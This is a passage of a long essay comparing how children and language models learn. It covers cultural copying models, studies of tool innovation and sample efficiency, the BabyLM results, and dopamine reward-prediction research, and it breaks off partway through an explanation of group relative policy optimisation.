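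Henrich and colleagues reply that people usually learn first from their parents and then switch if they see somebody doing better. The 2004 paper had already considered this. If a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, the change in average skill is

p × [−α + β(ε + ln N)].

A small p makes the change slower but leaves the threshold at 616. This calculation assumes that children who copy a parent lose nothing on average, which seems generous for a skill that is hard to copy. The reply also cites laboratory experiments in which group size affected how much skill people accumulated. It objects that several of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the model concerns the number of people who share information.

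The reply defers the Tasmanian case to another paper, and Vaesen and colleagues seem to have the better argument there, because a theory about the loss of difficult skills does not explain why people gave up an easy one. The general relation between population and technology is also still disputed. But the mechanism does not depend on Tasmania. Inaccurate copying can raise a group's skill if at least some learners choose whom to copy. If learners copy somebody at random, the ln N term drops out and average skill falls whenever α is more than 0.577β.

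### Prediction compared with a child's cultural learning

A language model learns from what people wrote down. In law or mathematics, writing is a large part of the culture, but in arrow-making it leaves out whatever the makers never put into words. A child in Tierra del Fuego could learn some of that by watching people make arrows, handling the arrows, and seeing some of them miss.

Unlike a text predictor, a cultural learner also chooses which examples to copy. Imagine that 100 web pages about treating a minor burn open with the same words, after which 70 recommend butter and 30 recommend cool water. A child who copies the person whose burns heal best will use water, while one who copies the majority will use butter. An ideal next-token predictor gives butter a probability of 0.7 and water 0.3. If it then writes by sampling from these probabilities, it is in effect copying a page at random,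 and in Henrich's model random copying brings no improvement.

This somewhat understates what the model learns, because real text has context. After the words "The burns specialist told her to use", water may well be the more probable continuation. The network has learned who says what, which a child would need to know to copy successful people. But the pretraining loss does not favour the specialist's advice over anyone else's. That preference has to come from people, who do most of the selecting that a child does for herself. A developer may filter the training text, annotators may choose between responses, or a user may ask for a specialist's opinion.

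Children also take account of a demonstrator's intentions. According to *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), they tend to copy actions that look intentional and leave out failed attempts and mistakes. (Overimitation, the copying of useless steps, is an exception, though the steps in those experiments looked deliberate.) During pretraining, a network is penalised as much for failing to predict a slip as for failing to predict a carefully chosen word. It may still represent what the writer is trying to do, since that helps to predict the next word, but it uses this to predict the text with its mistakes included rather than to leave them out, as a child can.

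The students in Lille found out how fast their wheels went, and a hunter finds out whether his arrows fly. Pretraining, by contrast, checks the model's predictions only against more text, including text that is wrong. After pretraining, developers can add a test by using reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, but only for some subjects.

Models already learn from earlier models, since people publish text that models wrote and some developers, including *K2-Horizon*'s, train on synthetic text. Henrich's model suggests that such a chain will lose skill if each model copies a typical output of the last one, and can gain skill if somebody keeps only the best outputs. At present, developers usually make that selection, often with the help of other models.

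Whether predicting human text amounts to cultural learning depends on the definition. *Imitation and innovation* (2015) counts behaviour as cultural if it spreads through a group and stays stable across generations. By that standard, much of what a language model produces is cultural, since it reproduces habits of writing and belief that have lasted for generations. Under the stricter test in *When does social learning become cultural learning?* (Heyes, 2017), social learning becomes cultural learning when it works through psychological mechanisms that genes or culture have specialised for cultural inheritance.

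Next-token prediction probably fails the stricter test, because nothing in it is specific to learning from people. The same procedure works on protein sequences, which nobody wrote. Instruction tuning comes closer, because developers designed it to pass on good answers. But the specialised part is the developers' choice of what to pass on, and the network still uses the same update rule as in next-token prediction.

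### Cultural technology or learner?

Yiu and colleagues regard a language model as a cultural technology, like writing, print or the library, which gives people better access to what other people already know. They think it is a mistake to treat the model as an individual and ask how intelligent it is. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made a similar case in Science in 2025. They added markets and bureaucracies to the comparison, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use.

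This view rests on a distinction between passing on a belief and finding out whether it is true. Perception and scientific theories have to fit the world, and new evidence can overturn them. Yiu and colleagues say that nothing in a language model's training serves to find out whether a belief is true. They object even to the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements, because it suggests that the model normally tells true representations from false ones.

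Yiu and colleagues also distinguish imitation from innovation. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They accept that this inference is new in a sense, but it stays within what the person already knew about ladders. In their view, real innovation goes beyond existing knowledge, usually through new contact with the world. Culture needs both because someone has to make the discoveries that imitation spreads.

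The opposing view is that language models are themselves learners. Unlike a library, a language model can adapt to what its users tell it, through in-context learning. Pretraining also enables it to handle sentences that nobody has written before, which requires more than storage and retrieval.

These two descriptions are compatible. An elder gives a young hunter access to what earlier hunters knew, and the elder can also learn. The two sides can usefully debate whether a system trained on text can discover things that the text does not contain. This is hard to test because it is unclear what counts as already known when the training text runs to trillions of words.

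### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tried to test this with everyday objects. For example, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round bottom that can be traced. In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with a compass, and the correct answer was the ruler. The researchers tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models.

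| Group | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The most striking result is that text-davinci-003 scored only 9%. Random choice among three objects would be right a third of the time, so the model was biased towards a wrong object. This must usually have been the ruler or its equivalent, as one would expect of a system that had learned which words occur together but little about what the objects can do.

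GPT-4 did better, scoring about nine points below the children, and the published standard errors imply that this gap is uncertain by roughly five points. So even in 2023, the best model was not clearly worse than the children, though it was clearly worse than the adults. The rise from 9% to 76% among models from one company is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what text can teach. But GPT-4 had also trained on images and human feedback, and Yiu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether either explains its better score.

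All five models are now out of date, so the figures apply only to systems from 2023. The task was also an undemanding test of innovation, because choosing a teapot from a list of three is easier than thinking of one, for both people and models.

A second set of experiments tested whether learners could discover how an unfamiliar machine works. The machine, a "blicket detector", lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one block is enough and sometimes it takes a combination, so the learner has to work out both the kind of rule and which blocks count. The word and the machine are both invented, so ordinary knowledge doesn't help much. Children as young as four worked this out by playing with the machine. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models and asked which blocks were blickets. The models did not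 find the right kind of rule.

This looks like good evidence that children can learn from the world in a way that text-trained models could not, although contact with the world was evidently not enough by itself. Two reinforcement-learning programs also did poorly, even though they could act on the machine and had practised on every kind of rule. A repeat with newer models would need a different puzzle, since some of the 2023 models cited the researchers' published articles on blickets as the source of their answers.

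### Discoveries by machines

Mathematics is a better place to look for machine discovery, because a new result is easier to recognise there. The simplest case to interpret is still FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in Nature in December 2023. A language model wrote short programs, a separate program ran them and scored the results, and the best programs went back into the model's prompt as examples for the next round. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a certain eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the largest set mathematicians had found.

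This process is much like that of Henrich's arrow-makers. The language model copied the best programs so far and mostly produced worse ones, and the scorer picked out the rare improvement for the model to copy in the next round. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. It contributed errors that were far more promising than random changes would have been, because it had learned from so much human code.

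FunSearch counts against the claim that a text-trained model can only help people access what they already know. But it also supports Yiu and colleagues on one point, because prediction alone was not enough to make the discovery. People also had to write a scorer to separate good programs from bad ones.

Developers have since reported much more ambitious results, including proofs of statements that mathematicians had not managed to prove. If these results hold up, the 2023 teapot scores are a poor guide to what machines can discover. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author says it means. When a proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, a company's announcement is weak evidence until independent mathematicians have read the proof.

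Even a verified proof by a recent model is weak evidence of what text prediction can do by itself, because developers also train these models with reward on checkable problems. The models have therefore had many chances to try something and learn whether it worked. Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because a machine can check a proof without a physical test, whereas someone has to shoot a new arrow to find out whether it flies better.

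### Learning from earlier machines

If selection and testing matter so much, one could build them into machine learners and see whether skill accumulates over generations. Jonathan Cook and colleagues did this in 2024 with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each new generation could observe the one before but also had to earn its own reward. Later generations did better than agents that had learned alone for a single lifetime with the same total experience. The tasks were small and simulated, so the study shows only that skill can accumulate across generations of machines.

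In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) asked how much a learner needs to understand about the expert it learns from. They simulated learners that did not work out what the expert wanted or believed, an ability often thought to explain why people learn so well from others. The simulated world was a board of 100 squares with walls and four special squares, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. Each learner spent ten rounds with an expert, a program that had already practised on the same board for 120 rounds, and then ten rounds alone.

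The learners used the expert in one of two ways. A *follower* favoured moves that would bring it closer to the expert. A *value-copier* added a bonus to its value estimate for any move it saw the expert make. Some learners of each kind also built a map, an estimate of where each move leads, and used it to rehearse moves between real ones.

While the expert was there, all of these learners scored higher than any learner without an expert. Those with maps also ended up with maps more like the expert's than a lone learner's map was, even though they had never seen the expert's map or tried to infer it. Following the expert took them to useful parts of the board, where they learned the layout for themselves. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the learners with maps recovered.

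So learners can pick up some of what an expert knows without modelling the expert's mind. At least for simple skills, the missing inference about intentions is therefore a less important difference between children and language models than it first appears. The value-copiers had an advantage over a child because they could see exactly which move the expert had made. The followers needed to see only where the expert was, which is closer to what a child sees.

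After the expert left, the followers with maps kept improving and eventually overtook the value-copiers. The scores of the followers without maps fell below those of similar learners that had never had an expert, apparently because these followers had learned little about the board away from the expert's usual path. Behaviour cloning has the same weakness when a network strays from its demonstrations. The problem may be less severe than this drop implies, because the researchers had tuned the followers' settings for the ten rounds with the expert and the lone learners' settings for all twenty.

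## Why do people learn from so much less data?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a critical web page hosted by Wellesley College, gets a similar number for a four-year-old by deliberately assuming far too much talk, 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day:

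100 × 60 × 12 × 365 × 4 = 105 million words.

The page suggests that the real figure at that age is ten to a hundred times smaller.

*K2-Horizon*'s largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, the 12-year-old's 100 million words come to about 130 million tokens, so the model had over 100,000 times as much language as the child.

This division leaves out several things. The child also sees, touches, moves around and can replay conversations in her head. Some of the model's synthetic text presumably restated things it had already read. The model also has to learn law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, which is more than any 12-year-old knows. If one student reads ten books to pass one exam and another reads a thousand to pass a hundred, the second has read 100 times as much but learns just as efficiently. Comparing efficiency requires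 measuring how much data each learner needs to reach the same level of skill.

### Where "a millionth" comes from

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel wrote that models are "1/1-millionth as sample efficient as humans during training". He was summarising the optimists' case, but he doesn't dispute the number, and he could have derived it from the estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, his essay from earlier that month. There he assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words in 18 years, close to Patel's figure of about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

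A model would have to train on 200 trillion tokens for the ratio to reach a million. With 10 trillion the ratio is 50,000, and with *K2-Horizon*'s 15.1 trillion it is about 75,000. So a million is near the top of Patel's range, even as a ratio of data.

Patel's example of driving is a fairer comparison, because it concerns one skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years as training.

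Counting sensory input as data narrows the gap. Patel thinks everything a person sees and hears before adulthood might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, *K2-Horizon*'s ratio falls to about 150. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a child's sensory experience may match or exceed the whole training corpus of a leading model, which would leave no gap in quantity. There is no agreed way to convert vision into tokens, and most of what a person sees is the same from one second to the next. Experiments that give people and models the same material avoid this problem.

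### Who is better at chess, Einstein or Elvis?

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and language models an invented ranking of five famous figures by their skill at chess. For example, the ranking might be Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt. Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein". They marked each statement true or false and then saw the correct answer. Each of the four neighbouring pairs appeared in one true and one false statement, always with the names in the same order.

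The test covered all ten possible pairs, in both orders and without feedback. Some items reversed a learned statement, as in "Einstein is worse than Lincoln". Others required the learner to link several statements, for example to compare Lincoln with Presley.

The researchers recruited 72 people online and showed them the eight statements 20 times, with arithmetic questions in between. They analysed data from the 54 who learned the statements to at least 80% accuracy. They also fine-tuned three open models of 67 to 70 billion weights on the same statements for 75 rounds.

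| | Rounds needed to pass 90% on the learned statements | Test score, Einstein ranked above Presley | Test score, Presley ranked above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 79% | 73% |

The models took 3.5 times as many rounds as people, far below a factor of a million. Both groups already knew English and had heard of Einstein, so the experiment measures how efficiently each adds new facts to what it already knows. The factor also depends on the researchers' fine-tuning settings.

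People and models differed more in how well they generalised than in how fast they learned. By the end of training, every fine-tuned model got all the learned statements right, while people got about 97% right. But the models did no better than guessing when the statements were reversed.

When Han and McClelland asked the 54 participants whether they had kept an explicit ranking in mind, 29 said they had done so to a large extent while learning, although nobody had told them to. People who used a ranking scored about ten points higher on the test than those who didn't, and answered faster. They had turned the separate statements into a single list before the test began, so they could answer a new question by comparing two items' positions on that list.

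The models could use such a list when given one. Llama 3.1 answered almost every question correctly when the researchers put the finished ranking in its prompt. When they put the individual statements in the prompt instead, the models scored above 90% on those statements within two rounds but still did worse than people on the test.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the analysis left out the 18 who failed to learn the statements, whereas no model failed. It also doesn't show that making a list caused the higher scores, since good learners may find it easier to make one. The models tested are older ones, and a current model trained to reason at length might well write out the ranking if the statements were in its prompt. But that would not fix the weakness in fine-tuning, which raised the probability of the right answers without reorganising the facts behind them.

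### Training a model on a child's supply of words

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. The organisers' corpus for the larger track included 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles. Models could train on their text up to ten times.

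Some of the entries came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. So the number of words a child encounters is nearly enough for a model to learn this kind of grammar. But the same models scored below 60% on a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing would score 50%, and did worse than people on tests of reading and inference. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a workshop paper in which models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation.

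Models therefore seem to need many of the extra trillions of tokens to learn about the world and how people use language, rather than to learn grammar. This makes the raw ratio a poor measure of how badly models learn *language*. The gap remains, though, because children learn about the world too.

The most effective entries changed the network's design or its training objective. In the 100-million-word track, the best entry to the competition averaged 36.6 across the tests, below the 43.5 reached by the previous year's winning method, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. In the 10-million-word track, the best entry scored 42.3 and beat a baseline of 37.4.

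### Is pretraining more like evolution?

The usual defence of the models is that a child doesn't start from nothing. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei agreed that the difference in data is real and a puzzle. He suggested that pretraining falls between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime, because a model, unlike a brain, starts from random weights. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has similarly described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

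Patel objects that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters, and each takes two bits because there are four kinds, for a total of about 750 megabytes. *K2-Horizon*'s 375 billion weights, at two bytes each, take 750 gigabytes, a thousand times as much. Most of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain. And as *AI Learning Efficiency* points out, any knowledge of language in it would have to suit every language, since a child can grow up speaking any of them.

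This rules out the idea that genes store anything like a trained network. But genes don't have to list the brain's connections one by one. A rule such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" is equally short for a thousand cells and for a billion. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings for learning and good objectives to learn from. If so, people largely inherit a better way to learn, and the inheritance explanation becomes hard to separate from the claim that brains have a better learning rule.

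*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) that tested whether structure without any knowledge can help a language model. They first trained a network to predict wordless patterns on a grid, each produced by a simple hidden rule. When the network then trained on ordinary text, it learned about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also did better than a network first trained on ten times as much web text. This is good evidence that the right starting structure saves data. The saving is tiny compared with a ratio of 100,000, but evolution has had much longer to produce a better structure.

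People also appear to depend heavily on the knowledge they bring to a task. Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters. Average completion time rose from under two minutes to over 20. But the players were adults, who could have learned about ladders in childhood, so we can't tell from this result how much of their advantage was inherited.

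Patel has another objection, which I find harder to answer on Amodei's behalf.

If pretraining stands in for evolution, a pretrained model should pick up new skills from as few examples as an educated adult does. Instead, developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. Amodei replied that the aim is for models to generalise, not to teach them every skill separately. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad range and generalised much better, and he expects the same pattern in reinforcement learning. If he is right, models should need fewer new examples as the range of training tasks grows.

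### Choosing, seeing and being spoken to

A learner who can choose her own data may need much less of it. Suppose you have to find a number between 1 and 1,000. If you ask whether it is above 500, and keep halving the remaining range with each question, you need about ten questions. If somebody instead reads out random numbers and tells you whether each is the right one, you will probably need hundreds. Curiosity may lead a child to point and ask "What's that?", which gets her the word she lacks. In pretraining, a model doesn't choose its text, so it may be trained on things it has already learned.

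BabyLM offers a weak test of this idea. One model in the 10-million-word track trained mostly on the words that were hardest for it to predict. It won the accuracy prize with a score of 58.3, against 57.3 for the best baseline. The gain was small, but the model could only select which words to train on within a fixed text and had no way to request new information.

Children's richer sensory input affects which words they learn first. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) compares babies' early words, such as "mommy" and "hi", with those of language models, such as "on" and "his". Models learn the most frequent words first, while babies start with words that matter in their surroundings.

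It is less clear that the senses reduce the amount of language a learner needs. BabyLM's image track received only one entry, which averaged 19.9 on the language tests. The best image-trained baseline scored 31.1, while the best text-only baseline scored 43.5. A paper in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also found that models trained on images and text did worse on purely linguistic tests. But captioned pictures provide much less than a child gets from handling a cup and hearing its name, so these results are better evidence about current methods than about children.

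Patel and Byrnes make a stronger argument against the idea that sensory data explains why people learn so efficiently. People born blind miss most of the sensory data that others receive, yet their general intelligence is no lower. The volume of visual data is therefore unlikely to be the explanation. The argument is weaker for touch and movement, which blind people still have.

Adults also adjust what they say to children, using short sentences about things nearby. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared language models trained on this speech with models trained on Wikipedia, in English, French and German, and found that the speech gave no consistent advantage in learning grammar. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that child-directed speech helped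 models trained on one language to learn grammar, but that Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning.

These experiments tested the words adults use, not their timing. A father who says "dog" just as his daughter looks at one gives her information that a transcript leaves out. BabyLM's interaction track came a little closer to this, since a larger model could respond to what the smaller one wrote. The best entry used reinforcement learning to learn from a Llama model's scores of its stories. It averaged 37.6, barely above that track's baseline and below the best text-only baseline. For 2026, BabyLM has dropped the separate tracks for images and interaction and lets entrants use both in the main tracks.

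### A bigger network or a better learning rule

The brain has something like 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and larger networks generally need less data. Patel uses a well-known formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) to work out how much this could help. For a model with N weights and D training tokens,

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, which means that the data could shrink by a factor of

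1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. On this formula, even an infinite network would close only a small part of a gap of thousands. The calculation extends the formula far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues studied, and it assumes that developers keep training in the same way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes instead to train enormous networks in unusually large steps on small, varied datasets. If that worked, the formula would no longer apply.

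Another way to save data is to learn a simulation of the world and practise inside it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of EfficientZero V2, which beat the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It still did badly at games that require long exploration before any reward. Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count as data when programs are compared with people. A person who plays chess in her head isn't paying attention to anything else, so she can't fit millions of extra games into her day.

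Even allowing for childhood, Byrnes knows of no existing algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because it would have been much easier than what they did. The essay's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. Nobody has tried this, and two years is hundreds of times as long as 30 hours, though the program would have had no childhood to learn from first.

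Han and McClelland's experiment is more direct evidence that the learning rules differ, because the people and the models learned from the same sentences. But it doesn't identify the rule people use. The people who made a ranking may have reasoned it out deliberately, which a model can also do in its prompt, rather than changed their synapses in some special way.

### Does efficiency during training matter?

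Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers generalisation the more fundamental problem. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique, and said that another student who does well after only 100 hours is likely to have the better career.

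Sutskever's evidence was mostly informal. He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Models have become much better at programming since then, so this example may be out of date. The failure on reversed statements is better evidence for his claim, because Han and McClelland could check exactly what the models had learned.

The main reply is that we should measure how quickly a model learns within a session, not how efficiently it learns during training, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Amodei says trained models adapt very well to the contents of a long prompt. Han and McClelland's results partly support him, since models with the statements in their prompt learned them in two rounds, while people took ten.

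But models seem to need a great deal of training before they can learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning, and they cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least 19 times as much language as the 12-year-old has encountered. Children learn quickly from a few examples without needing that much.

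Whether this matters depends on the task. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, and a model can attempt the same exercise thousands of times, so inefficient training can still work. Patel's counterexamples are winning an election and building a company. Few people have done either, the result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election to see which speech made the difference. A model could become good at such work only by generalising from other tasks or by learning from very few cases, whether in its prompt or through changes to its weights.

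## Do people learn by maximising reward?

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, and many neuroscientists think part of the brain learns in a similar way. Their main evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that a small group of neurons in the midbrain sends to areas involved in motivation and action. This evidence is about how the brain learns, and a brain could learn from errors in predicting reward even if much of what a person does has some other aim.

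### A light, a lever and a drop of juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light, although nothing else had happened in between.

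This pattern matches the reward prediction error from temporal-difference learning, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its expected reward just before the light is about 0.

| Event | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before training | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
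| Juice arrives, after training | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Juice fails to arrive, after training | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Firing drops |

Between 55% and 80% of the neurons behaved like this. They responded the same way to a piece of apple as to juice, so the burst signalled to the rest of the brain how good an event was but not what it was. The match is impressive because Sutton and Barto had developed the formula more than a decade earlier, from studies of how animals behave.

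The error signal also explains why a rat can fail to learn about a cue that food always follows. If a light has always come before food, the rat learns to expect food after the light. If a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and δ is zero. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in this kind of situation. The rats then did learn about the added cue. This is stronger evidence than the recordings because it shows that the signal can cause learning. Other researchers have found similar signals in several species and with different methods, and Dudhabhate and Costa consider this one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

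However, temporal-difference learning is a way to predict reward, and an animal that used it only to predict would not be maximising anything. Schultz and colleagues suggest that the same prediction error also helps the animal choose actions, which would make it more like a machine trained by reinforcement learning.

### Looking back for a cause

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a different role for dopamine. In their account, an animal searches its memory after something good happens to find what came before it, whereas in the usual account it learns how often a reward follows a cue.

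Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets a drop of sugar water after each one. If a researcher then adds 100 drops with no tone, every tone still leads to sugar, but only half of the drops follow a tone. If the mouse knows how common tones and drops are, it can use the share of drops that follow a tone to work out the share of tones that lead to sugar (0.5 × 200/100 = 1). According to Jeong and colleagues, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its cause.

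The two accounts predict the same results in most experiments, including the one with the juice. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, an area where prediction errors usually show up clearly. These are five of the tests.

| What happened to the mice | What a prediction error would do | What dopamine did |
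|---|---|---|
| They got their first ever sugar water, at random times about 12 seconds apart | Start high and fall slightly | Rose with experience in every mouse |
| They waited longer than usual for a drop | Be smaller | Was larger |
| The delay between tone and sugar went from 3 seconds to 9 | Shrink at the tone | Did not change significantly |
| Sugar stopped following the tone | Disappear as the mice stopped licking in anticipation | Persisted well after they stopped |
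| A second tone sounded before the first tone's sugar arrived | Fall below normal | Rose, but less than usual |

The first result is the hardest to explain on the usual account, because a reward is most surprising when the animal has no reason to expect it. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn to like sugar.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) was the main experimental reply. The researchers also gave mice extra rewards, but for some mice a different cue preceded each extra reward. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When the extra rewards had their own cue, neither changed. The original cue preceded a smaller share of rewards in both cases, so mice that learned only by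 looking back from each reward to what came before it should have licked less in both.

A forward-looking account can explain the difference. A mouse that may get sugar at any moment expects some even in silence, so the cue improves its prospects less. If every extra drop has its own cue, silence still means that no sugar is coming yet. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that dopamine does signal prediction errors if we account for what the animal believes about the task.

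*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), which supports the causal account, calls this conclusion premature because the mice may have treated the two cues as the same kind of thing. Every reward would then still have followed a cue of that kind, which would have protected the original association. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the causal account harder to refute unless researchers separately measure how similar the cues seem to mice. The experiment also doesn't explain the rising response to unannounced sugar.

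*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports another result that is hard to explain with the standard models. The amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the previous one. When rewards come a tenth as often, a mouse learns ten times as much from each, so it learns about the same amount per hour. An ordinary temporal-difference learner with a fixed step size would learn more per hour from more frequent rewards, as would a language model that practised more problems in that time.

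Defenders of the prediction-error account of dopamine have given up its simplest version. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls the original account "probably too simple". The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* says that no model explains all the observations, but compares temporal-difference models to the ideal gas law, which is useful although no real gas obeys it exactly.

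The best replacement may be a more general kind of prediction error. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before any reward was involved. Dudhabhate and Costa describe other studies in which dopamine neurons responded when one reward replaced another of similar value. If these findings hold up, dopamine helps animals learn what will happen as well as how good it will be.

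### Repeating what one did before

A different set of dopamine neurons seems not to respond to reward at all. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, taught mice to go to one side for water when they heard mostly low tones and to the other side when they heard mostly high ones. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region the mice needed to do the task well.

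Dopamine there rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. The rise shrank as the mouse learned which way to turn after each sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the movement was the same. Getting more or less water than expected made no significant difference. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly it expected to do it. If a mouse expects to turn left after a sound with probability 0.5 and then does so, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the error is 0.1.

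Next-token prediction uses an error of the same form. If a network gives the actual next word a probability p, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. On this account, part of the mouse's brain learns by behavioural cloning, using the mouse's own actions as the demonstrations.

To test whether the signal causes learning, the researchers artificially released dopamine as the mice turned in response to a sound. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make that turn after that sound. Releasing dopamine at the time of the outcome didn't have this effect. The mice also didn't seem to enjoy the stimulation, since they didn't spend more time where they received it.

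A mouse that only repeated its past actions would never learn the task, because it would start by turning left and right equally often and carry on doing so. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors failed in this way, while one with only reward prediction errors succeeded and one with both learned faster. The mice's behaviour fits these simulations. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

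So an animal can first find a good action by seeking reward and then keep it through repetition. This would explain why somebody who has changed jobs drives towards the old office one morning. She takes a route that used to get her to work because she has driven it so often. The evidence for this second signal comes mostly from mice. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats, so it may have several functions.

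### Two correct answers out of eight

Language models learn from reward in a much simpler way. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of

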